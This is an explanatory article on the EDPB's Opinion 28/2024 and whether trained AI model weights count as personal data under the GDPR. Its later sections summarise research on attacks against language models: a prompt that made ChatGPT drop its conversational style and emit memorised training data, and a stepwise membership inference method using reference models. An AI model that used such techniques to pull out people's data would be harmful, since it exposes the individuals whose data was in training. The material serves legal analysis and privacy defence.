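# Are trained AI models anonymous? EDPB Opinion 28/2024 on personal data in model weights

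## What the Irish regulator asked and why anonymity matters

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people. National regulators, which the law calls supervisory authorities, enforce it. They sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose main job is to ensure the law is applied consistently across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

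Developers train large AI models on enormous collections of text and images, much of which concerns real people. Regulators disagreed about whether the finished model still contains personal data in the legal sense. The EDPB addressed this question in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that regulators have to examine each model on its own facts.

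### What depends on the answer

The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, storing it, giving a copy to a customer, publishing it or running it does not in itself fall under the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to collecting personal data and training on it, even if the resulting model is anonymous. It also applies to any personal data processed when the model is used. For example, if a bank employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot, the bank is processing that customer's data.

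If the model is not anonymous, the model file itself contains personal data, and storing personal data counts as processing. Every organization that keeps a copy and decides for itself why and how to use it is then a controller, responsible for that processing. A controller needs a legal basis, which is one of the six grounds for lawful processing in Article 6 of the GDPR. These include consent and legitimate interest, and AI developers mostly rely on the latter. The people whose data is in the model, known as data subjects, have the right to ask each controller what it holds about them, to have errors corrected, to object to processing based on legitimate interest and, in certain circumstances, to have their data erased.

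Erasure requests could be very difficult to handle if a model is not anonymous, which gives developers a reason to prefer that it is. A shop can delete a customer's account by deleting an entry in a database. A model usually has no such entry because, as the EDPB acknowledges, it consists of parameters, not separate records that can be isolated. If the developer has published the model and a thousand firms have downloaded it, there are also a thousand copies, possibly with a thousand controllers.

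### Personal data and anonymous information

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information" that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. The draft updates guidance from 2014, and the public could comment on it until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

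Most of the difficulty lies in the word "identifiable". Almost any information could lead to a person if someone had unlimited time and access, so a law that counted every such possibility would leave nothing anonymous. Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, limits the test to ways of identifying someone that the controller or another person is "reasonably likely" to use. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors, such as the cost and time needed and the technology available. Singling a person out from others can be enough to identify them, even if their name remains unknown.

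The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. This may be because the law prohibits the identification or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. The European Commission has proposed putting this wording into legislation. Stalla-Bourdillon considers that problematic in *Deja vu in data protection*, even though the proposal seems only to restate the court's words.

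In an example adapted from the EDPB's draft, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts carry no names, and nobody could identify a patient from them alone. They remain personal data for the hospital because it still has the full files and can match the extracts to them. For the institute, the extracts are anonymous if it has no realistic way to identify patients, such as getting hold of the hospital's files or matching a rare diagnosis and admission date with a story in the local newspaper. If the institute only analyzed the records on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to match them would make the extracts personal data for the institute too.

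### What training does to a model

Unlike the extracts in that example, a trained model is not readable. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the signal from one unit affects the next. The weights, also called parameters, largely determine what the model produces for a given input.

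Training sets these numbers. At the start they are more or less random, and so is the output. The developer's software feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times with further examples. For a model that classifies images, the input is the pixels and the desired output is the right label. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the task is to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. The result is a very long list of numbers, with no copy of the training texts stored alongside it.

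The weights mostly reflect general patterns, such as grammar or widely repeated facts. But a model can also retain details of particular training records, such as one person's phone number, which is called memorization. Extraction means recovering training data from a model, through its answers or directly from its weights. Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients of one clinic.

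The EDPB follows the EU's AI Act in distinguishing an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system. Its developer may add a filter that blocks answers containing phone numbers, but the filter doesn't change the model's weights.

### The request of September 2024

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead supervisory authority for many of the world's largest technology companies, so it receives a large share of the complaints about AI. Its *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), dated 4 September, reported complaints from people in Ireland and, through other regulators, from across the European Economic Area. It also reported that individual regulators had already considered some of the key issues and reached different views. Hamburg's regulator, for example, had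 taken the position that large language models do not store personal data. The Board had no common position on the legal basis for training or on whether a trained model still involves processing of personal data.

The Commission made its request under Article 64(2) of the GDPR. This provision allows any supervisory authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission to ask for an opinion on a matter of general application, or one with effects in more than one member state. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion* notes that the Irish regulator had never used this power before. The power has limits. As the EDPB (2022) explains in guidance first written for its own members, an authority cannot use it to have the Board decide a pending case, only to clear up the legal issue underneath. The Irish questions are accordingly abstract and name no company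 or product:

1. Does a finished model trained on personal data in all cases fall outside the definition of personal data? If so, at what stage does the processing of personal data end? If not, when is the model personal data? And how can a developer demonstrate that its model does not process any?
2. If a controller relies on legitimate interest to create or update a model, how should it show that this basis is appropriate, both for data collected from the data subjects themselves (first-party data) and for data from elsewhere, such as web pages (third-party data)?
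3. How should a controller show the same for processing after training, when the model is in use?
4. If someone developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data, how does that affect the lawfulness of using the model afterwards?

Because the first question includes the words "in all cases", a single kind of model from which personal data can be obtained is enough for a "no". The Board could therefore answer without judging any model on the market. The fourth question depends in part on the first, because the Irish regulator asked it separately for models that process personal data and models that do not. The regulator also asked whether deleting the training data afterwards makes a difference, and whether building a model into a larger system could make it possible to re-identify people.

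In its reply, the EDPB simplified the vocabulary to two terms: "development phase" for everything before a model is put to use, including data collection and training, and "deployment phase" for everything after.

The Board had little time because an Article 64(2) opinion is due within eight weeks, with a possible extension of six. Its members adopt the opinion by simple majority. The Board's chair and the Irish regulator considered the file complete on 13 September, and the chair used the extension, which put the final deadline at about 20 December. The EDPB (2024) "exceptionally" agreed to hold a remote public event on 5 November to collect input from companies, NGOs, law firms and academics. It adopted the opinion on 17 December and published it the next day. In a statement from the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), its chair, Des Hogan, welcomed the opinion as an agreement on "some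 of the core issues". A fellow commissioner, Dale Sunderland, expected it to help with the many AI complaints already on file and in talks with companies before they launch new models in the EU.

### Legal weight

The EDPB addresses the opinion to supervisory authorities, not to companies. It gives them a framework for assessing specific cases, leaves them to investigate individual models, and says they should take "utmost account" of its considerations. Controllers keep all their existing duties, including being able to demonstrate compliance.

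Authorities probably have no legal obligation to take "utmost account" of Opinion 28/2024. The GDPR uses that phrase in Article 64(7) for a different type of opinion, which an authority must request before it adopts certain draft decisions, for example on standard data protection clauses. In April 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, drew this distinction in a case Meta had brought against another, earlier Article 64(2) opinion, on platforms that make users choose between paying and consenting to targeted advertising. According to a case digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court found nothing in the GDPR that requires authorities to take utmost account of opinions on general matters. Such opinions have no binding effect, so Meta could not challenge this one in court. The same reasoning fits Opinion 28/2024 just as well. Meta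 appealed in July 2025, according to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

When Opinion 28/2024 came out, the law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients that it bound the authorities but not companies. The claim about authorities is hard to maintain after the General Court's order, but the firm's practical point still holds. If an authority does not follow an opinion, another authority or the European Commission can bring the matter back to the Board, which then adopts a binding decision. The EDPB reads the GDPR as allowing this for Article 64(2) opinions too. A regulator would be free to keep treating every language model as anonymous, but the Board could later overrule it.

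A company that disagrees with the opinion therefore has to wait for a decision that applies it. It can contest a national regulator's decision in the national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the opinion is valid. In February 2026, in a case that WhatsApp brought, the Court of Justice held that the Board's binding decisions can also be challenged before the EU courts, as Pingen reports in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*.

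### What the Board left out

The opinion covers only models trained with personal data. The Irish regulator had also asked the Board to leave aside other laws such as the AI Act, which the opinion uses mainly for definitions.

The EDPB names several GDPR subjects that it does not analyze, although they may be important for AI models. One is automated decision-making, including profiling, for which Article 22 contains extra safeguards. Another is compatibility of purposes, which concerns whether a controller may reuse data it collected for something else. The Board also leaves aside data protection by design and the impact assessments that controllers must carry out before high-risk processing.

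The largest gap concerns special categories of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data, with limited exceptions. The Board cites a 2023 Court of Justice judgment on bulk collection, which held that if a controller cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when collecting it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Anyone who scrapes the open web at scale will almost certainly collect sensitive data. A developer could therefore meet all the opinion's conditions for legitimate interest and still breach Article 9.

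## Whether model weights can be personal data

Weights are personal data only if they relate to an identifiable person. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that they do not relate to anyone. The EDPB took a different view in its December opinion.

### Hamburg's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the most detailed official case against treating weights as personal data. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

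The Hamburg argument starts with how a language model handles text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The software turns each token into a number, and during training the model learns how tokens relate to each other. For example, it learns that "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would produce the German word *Mühe* (effort). The Commissioner argues that the trained model contains only general patterns of language, not the full name, and that an answer mentioning Mia Müller is newly generated text.

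The Commissioner then looked at what the Court of Justice had treated as personal data in earlier cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. In each case the information pointed to a particular person or to something connected with them. A fragment like "ller" does not, and in the Commissioner's view neither do the learned relationships between fragments. The Commissioner therefore concluded that weights lack the "direct, targeted association to individuals" found in the Court's cases. If that is right, there is no need to ask how easily anyone could identify a person from the weights.

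The Commissioner knew that researchers had extracted training data from language models, and made a second argument in case this was legally relevant. An output may match the training data by coincidence, and an attacker can only rule that out by comparing the output with the original data, which developers rarely publish in full. Attacks also take time and expertise, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany, so attacks may not count as means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

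Under this view, companies could keep a language model on their own servers without the GDPR applying to the file, and nobody could demand access to the model's contents or their erasure. The GDPR would still cover training, prompts and answers. If a company's chatbot gave false information about someone, that person could ask the company to correct the output. The Commissioner also advises companies to install filters against extraction, which is slightly inconsistent with the view that the model contains no personal data.

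### The EDPB's answer

The EDPB largely accepts this technical account but draws a different conclusion. It considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects that look nothing like the original data but still retain its information. If someone can obtain information about an identifiable person in the training data by reasonable means, the model is not anonymous.

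The Board relies on a broad reading of "any information" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. It does not have to be accurate either, so a wrong date of birth inferred statistically from a model can still be personal data.

This is a good answer to the point about tokens. A phone book also consists of letters and digits that mean nothing individually, and the test is whether their arrangement carries information about someone. The Hamburg Commissioner had rejected a comparison with encryption because no key can restore a model's entire training set. That is true, but the Board's argument only requires information about one person.

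The Board concludes that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". This means that such models are not always anonymous, though it could be misread as saying that they never are. The Board immediately calls for a case-by-case assessment and then explains how a model can qualify as anonymous, which it would have no reason to do if none could. The ambiguous wording probably echoes the Irish regulator's question.

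### The two-part test

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant, given the means reasonably likely to be used:

1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, which includes inferring it probabilistically.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not.

The assessment also covers unintended reuse or disclosure of the model, for example after a leak. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject". A model that reveals nothing about ten million people is therefore not anonymous if a user could realistically obtain one woman's home address from it.

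A few paragraphs earlier, the Board uses stricter wording, under which a regulator needs sufficient evidence that, with reasonable means, personal data "cannot" be extracted and "any output" does not relate to people in the training data. Almost no language model would pass if this wording were taken literally. Suppose someone pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a summary. If the colleague also appeared in the training data, the summary relates to a person in the training data, even though everything in it came from the email.

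The two versions are easier to reconcile if the later one is the test and the earlier one is a loose description of the evidence. The Board introduces the later version with "In sum", repeats it in the executive summary, and takes the word "insignificant" from the Court's case law. The Board's draft guidelines on anonymization confirm that the likelihood of identification does not have to be zero.

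Nolte, Finck and Meding, three researchers at the University of Tübingen, nevertheless adopt the strict version in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) and call it "a very high bar to clear". They also read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The Board said only that models are very likely to need a thorough evaluation, which leaves the result open.

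### A voice clone, an internal model and a public model

The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on recordings of one person to imitate their voice cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce something about a person in the training data. The same goes for a model designed to supply personal data from its training set when someone asks about a particular person. These are the easiest cases, because a regulator does not need to test how well the models resist attack.

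An internal model is harder to judge. Suppose a company trains a model on its customer service emails and only employees can use it. The Board accepts that fewer people and fewer methods need to be considered than with a public model, so a regulator may settle for less testing. But employees count too, so if one of them can type in a customer's name and get details of an old complaint, the model fails the second part of the test. The company also has to consider outsiders who might gain access. The EDPB's draft guidelines list rogue employees and cybercriminals among those who may be relevant.

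Anyone can download the weights of a public open-weight model, so an unknown number of people can try to extract personal data from it, using methods that can't all be known in advance. They can also run the model without the developer's output filters. The Board therefore insists that an assessment of anonymity should consider direct access to the model as well as access through a chatbot. An open-weight model can still qualify as anonymous, for instance if its training data contained very little about people or its training method kept memorization low enough.

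A model that passes the test once may fail it later. According to the draft guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again if better techniques or newly available information make identification likely enough. A company can retest an internal model and withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### The scholarly dispute

Nolte and colleagues reply to the Hamburg and Danish regulators that the format of the information does not matter, since a JPEG or MP3 file can also contain personal data that nobody can read directly. They add that a language model, unlike a statistical report, can produce information about a person when a user enters their name. The information does not have to be accurate, they argue, just as a blurred photograph may be enough to identify someone.

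Their remaining argument comes from an experiment with GPT-J 6B, a language model. When they entered "The last name of the president of the USA is", the model continued with "Trump". They then edited the weights so that the continuation was "Macron". The edit did not change the answer to an unrelated prompt about the Eiffel Tower, but it also did not change the answer to a differently worded question about the president, which was still "Trump".

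The experiment is decent evidence that weights can hold facts about a person and that these facts are hard to remove completely. It provides little evidence about ordinary people, though, because the researchers chose a president, whose name appears in training data far more often than most people's. They did so to avoid exposing anyone less well known.

If such a model is personal data, academics would also need a legal basis to publish it online or even to download it. Nolte and colleagues admit that the GDPR's duties are very hard to meet for such models, but they don't think practical difficulties can decide whether the GDPR applies.

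The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch and Böhme had already argued in a 2023 article that large language models are personal data. Ruschemeier cites that article in *Generative AI and data protection* (2025) to support the point that many people are likely to be identifiable in public language models.

Pesch returned to the subject in August 2025 in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner. Pesch argues that identification is highly likely or even certain for public general-purpose models, because researchers keep trying to extract personal data from them and keep succeeding. The Hamburg Commissioner had used the same fact to support the opposite conclusion, taking it as a sign that only researchers would go to so much trouble. Pesch's argument is stronger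 here, because the GDPR refers to means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use, with no exception for researchers.

Pesch accepts that a language model may be anonymous even if someone can extract personal data from it, as long as identification is unlikely given all the circumstances. A transcription feature in a messaging app, for example, is much less likely to output personal training data than a public model that researchers attack regularly.

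David Rosenthal takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article for the Swiss law firm VISCHER. He thinks Hamburg was wrong to look at single tokens and at attacks, since an ordinary question gets Donald Trump's birthday from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But a model cannot contain everything in its training data. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, takes up 350 gigabytes, while its training data took up about 45 terabytes, 128 times as much. A model mostly retains only information that occurs frequently in that data.

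Rosenthal suggests checking whether an answer stays the same when the user varies the wording of the question and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Trump's birthday passes this check. For the privacy activist Max Schrems, GPT-4o gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three different temperatures. Rosenthal concludes that the model contained the month and year but not the day. But when the question used the name "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October with a relatively high probability, so the result can depend on which version of a name the user tries.

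Rosenthal thinks that even information that passes this check is not personal data for everyone. If the people using a model have no reason to enter a prompt that would bring out someone's data, the model contains no personal data for them. The same model could therefore contain personal data for the operator of a public chatbot but not for a firm that only uses it to translate manuals. Rosenthal believes that many applications, perhaps most, are like the second example.

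The EDPB's test is stricter. It covers data that people obtain unintentionally, and it takes into account what someone with direct access to the weights could do. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB also warns against relying on people's lack of motivation to identify someone, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident.

The Hamburg Commissioner may no longer defend its original position. In a footnote, Pesch reports that the Commissioner expressly abandoned it at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in a case about Meta's AI training that the court decided in May 2025. The report is second-hand, based on two independent sources that Pesch does not name. A change of position would be plausible after the EDPB's opinion, but the Commissioner does not appear to have confirmed it publicly or withdrawn the paper.

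### Personal data for one holder and anonymous for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, which did not concern AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form, so Deloitte could not tell who had written them without further information. Some of those affected complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

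Pseudonymized data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It may be anonymous for the recipient, as with the hospital's extracts described earlier. But the Court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's own point of view at the time it collected the comments, regardless of what Deloitte could do with them. The Court sent the case back to the General Court.

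The EDPB built this approach into its draft guidelines, which mention AI models as a kind of aggregated data from which someone may still infer facts about individuals. As far as is publicly known, the guidelines are not final, so the details may change. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) still described them as a draft on 19 October, shortly before the consultation closed.

The draft does little to help developers. A developer has the weights and often the training data too, so it is well placed to extract information and check it. Even for a developer that couldn't identify anyone, the data becomes personal if the developer is reasonably likely to pass the model to a recipient that may have realistic means of identifying people.

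The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on extraction, such as one in a model's terms of use, as a legal prohibition. It accepts such a ban only as a supplement to technical measures. It generally assumes that people obey laws, but evidence such as earlier breaches in comparable situations can rebut this assumption. Hamburg's argument that attacks may be illegal would therefore be weaker for a model that anyone in the world can download.

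A customer that uses a model through an API (an interface for sending prompts to a model on the provider's servers) never holds the weights, and storing them is normally the provider's responsibility. The customer can still obtain personal data by prompting the model, so it has duties for its prompts and the answers, much as Hamburg advised. If the provider instead trains and hosts a model on the customer's instructions, using the customer's records, then whether the model is anonymous is judged from the customer's perspective for both of them. The provider can't call the model anonymous just because its own staff can't tell whom the names refer to.

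Someone who downloads the weights and decides how to use them has to assess for themselves whether the weights are personal data. Under Rosenthal's approach, a small firm that uses an open-weight model to sort invoices could probably end its assessment on the ground that nobody at the firm would ask the model about private individuals. Under the draft guidelines, the firm would need to show that identification is unlikely for more objective reasons, such as cost or missing information. It would also have to take into account the abilities of any specialist it could easily hire.

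The firm might have one good argument, based on the EDPB's view that a technique is not effective enough if the person using it can only guess which of its results are correct. When the model produces an address for an unknown person, a firm without the training data may only be able to guess whether it is right. This revives part of Hamburg's argument about checking outputs against the original data, but it won't help if a quick web search can confirm the address. If the firm later publishes its own version of the model, it will also have to consider what everyone who downloads it could find out.

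## What attacks on models show and what would prove anonymity

Whether a model passes the EDPB's two-part test depends on what personal data someone could realistically extract from it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked models, and the Board cites several of their papers.

### Personal data recovered from language models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 passages with it and ranked them by signs of memorization. One sign was that GPT-2 gave a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model did. Ordinary sentences are fairly probable under both, so a large gap suggests that the bigger model has retained the passage from its training data. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and asked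 OpenAI to check them against the training data. They found that 604 were memorized.

Most of the 604 had little to do with private life. The largest groups were news (109) and log files or error reports (79). Outside the news, 46 contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32, of which 16 were for private individuals and 16 for businesses. In one case the researchers recovered a person's name, postal and email addresses, and phone and fax numbers. The researchers had selected the most promising candidates, so these figures show that a model can reveal personal data but not how often it does.

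Repetition made memorization more likely. In one test, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every web link of a certain type that occurred at least 33 times in its training data, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. All the repetitions were on a single page. One page that repeats a person's details may therefore be enough to put them at risk, even if they aren't famous.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked models that companies were offering to the public, including the one behind ChatGPT at the time. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output consisted of long passages copied from a large collection of web text, a lower share than for any other model they tested. A type of prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style raised the rate about 150-fold. With $200 worth of queries,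 they obtained more than 10,000 different passages of training data. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing.

The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and found memorized ones in 16.9%, or about 2,500. Yet they write that they recovered the details of "dozens of individuals". The numbers may differ because their category includes web addresses and possibly company contact details, which the GDPR would often not treat as personal data.

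Hamburg's regulator had argued that attacks take time and expertise. In this case the queries were cheap, but checking the results against nine terabytes of text took three weeks on a powerful machine. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB considers that time and cost would not generally stop anyone from using existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to reduce both.

The longest passages recovered in these studies were not personal data. Carlini and colleagues recovered 1,450 lines of a source code file, and Nasr and colleagues recovered complete poems and a website's terms of service. These finds matter for copyright but are weak evidence about anonymity. A developer also can't rely on a test that only counts long copied passages. Nasr and colleagues counted copies of at least 50 tokens, and a phone number is much shorter, so such a test can miss a real number in an otherwise new sentence.

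Newer studies look for personal data directly. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sent GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, the same prompt 5,000 times, without naming anyone in it. On average, the answers contained 374 different email addresses that also appear in the model's training data, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. The study counted only addresses found in the training data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one.

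Later training may not overwrite such details. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails and then trained it further to follow instructions, as companies commonly do. Most of the personal data remained extractable. The researchers suspect that short, unusual strings of digits survive because the second round of training has nothing to do with them. This result is most relevant to companies that train a model on their own correspondence, and less relevant to a general chatbot, for which a given set of emails is a tiny part of the training data.

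### Why one attempt is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model produces a certain record with probability p each time, the probability of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a prompt makes a model output a man's phone number once in 1,000 attempts on average. Someone who tries the prompt once will almost certainly not see the number, but the probability of seeing it at least once rises to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts and to 90% after about 2,300. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes measuring memorization this way. Developers often test for memorization with a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and such a test can miss the phone number.

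But the person making 1,000 attempts also gets up to 999 other answers and has to recognize the right one. The real number is fairly well hidden if the wrong ones all look equally plausible, but not if the person can check each number in an online directory. The difference matters legally because the EDPB doesn't count a technique as effective if its user can only guess which results are correct.

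### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, but it can still do harm. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested their attacks on hospital discharge records, among other data, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, an early paper that the EDPB also cites.

The strongest attacks compare the model with others trained for the purpose, called reference models:

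1. The attacker collects a pool of records, including the one in question, and trains many reference models on random halves of the pool. About half of these models train on the record and half do not.
2. For each reference model, the attacker measures the loss on the record, which is a number for how badly the model predicts it. The loss tends to be lower if the model trained on the record.
3. This gives two ranges of typical values, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it.
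4. The attacker measures the loss of the model under attack and works out which range it fits better.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) that an outsider can't use such an attack to prove that a model was trained on a particular record. To convince a judge, the outsider would have to show that the attack has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags a record the model was not trained on. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on the record. Nobody outside the company knows the full training data of a commercial model, and training a new one without the record would cost far too much.

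Some researchers estimate an attack's false-positive rate on texts written after the model's training ended, since these can't have been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues object that newer texts also differ in other ways, such as by mentioning later dates and events. The attack may therefore only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

They accept some other kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later gives the true number a higher probability than every other nine-digit number, the odds of a coincidence are about one in a billion. Extracting a long passage word for word also counts as proof, because a model is very unlikely to produce it without having trained on it. Ordinary people rarely have either kind of proof for their own data.

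The EDPB lists this paper among its references for the statement that membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios", but the paper doesn't really argue that. Despite the paper's objection, the attacks can still help assess anonymity, because a developer knows what was in the training data and can measure how often an attack is wrong, at least for models small enough to train repeatedly.

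Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well attacks can tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and one billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. They measured success as the probability that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The attacks stayed below 0.7 when the researchers trained a model on each record once and matched the amount of training data to the model's size, as is usual for large models. Training on the same records repeatedly raised the risk. For one small model, the figure rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the training data and used it twice.

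They also looked at the 1,000 records that one attack rated most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But the researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer has to test for extraction and membership inference separately, because a record can be exposed to one and not the other.

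These models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data was fixed, but size had no consistent effect when the researchers increased the data in proportion.

### How much a model can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total capacity of models by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

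At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a modern training set. This supports David Rosenthal's point that a model can't contain everything it was trained on. The limit is much less reassuring for any one person, because a random ten-digit phone number takes up about 33 bits, so the same model could in principle hold more than 100 million of them. Real models use most of their capacity for other things, and Morris and colleagues found that memorization of individual records declines once the training data exceeds the capacity. But that decline is an average, and the EDPB's test applies to every data subject.

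### The evidence the EDPB asks for

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must support the claim with evidence, and the EDPB lists what regulators should look for. They should first ask how the developer chose its sources of training data, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymized data instead, and whether it filtered out personal data it did not need. They should then look at the training method, including regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and "crucially" privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Output filters also count, but only as protection against queries that could draw out personal data.

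The list also covers audits, code reviews and tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. The developer should document all of this, along with the attackers it considered, who ran the tests and the ratio of training data to parameters. The list is neither complete nor compulsory, and no item on it is conclusive. If the regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

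The Board warns that passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". For example, ChatGPT would have done very well in early 2023 on a test of the extraction methods known then, a few months before Nasr and colleagues found their new prompt.

### Comparing models with and without one person's data

In the 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB describes more precisely what a test should establish. Data that meets three criteria can safely count as anonymous, and the most important one for AI models is "No Inference". A model meets this criterion if no one can use the model to infer something about a particular person that could affect that person's rights and interests, beyond what follows from general knowledge or data about the population.

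Ideally, the developer traces the inference to its source. This is rarely possible with a neural network, so the Board suggests comparing a model trained on the full dataset with one trained on the same dataset without John Smith's records. If both predict equally well that he commutes by car, the prediction comes from data about people like him, such as others in his town. If only the first produces his phone number, that model relates to John Smith and fails the criterion. The developer then needs to analyze further whether the model is still anonymous. If the original data no longer exists, the developer can still try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

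The comparison is a sensible definition but hard to carry out. Training a large model a second time may cost millions, and the developer would have to do it for each person. One extra run per person wouldn't be enough, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. Hayes and colleagues found that an attack's prediction for a single record could easily flip from one run to the next.

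The draft also doesn't specify whether the comparison applies to a model's weights or to its answers, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE based on the institute's reply to the EDPB's consultation. If customers can only query a model, its answers might pass even if its weights would not.

### Differential privacy

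Differential privacy guarantees a limit on the difference between the two models for everyone in the dataset, without anyone having to train the second one. Let D be the training data, D′ the same data without one person's records, M the training process and S any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

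and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The parameter δ (delta) allows for a very small probability that the limit fails. To achieve this, the developer caps how far any single example can shift the weights during training and adds random noise to the shifts.

How much protection this gives depends on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's data was in the training set. If δ is zero, then after studying the model the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, and 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty, though real attacks may achieve much less. According to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Brännvall and colleagues summarize, ε values below 1 are considered reasonable,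 but many deployments have used values between 1 and 20.

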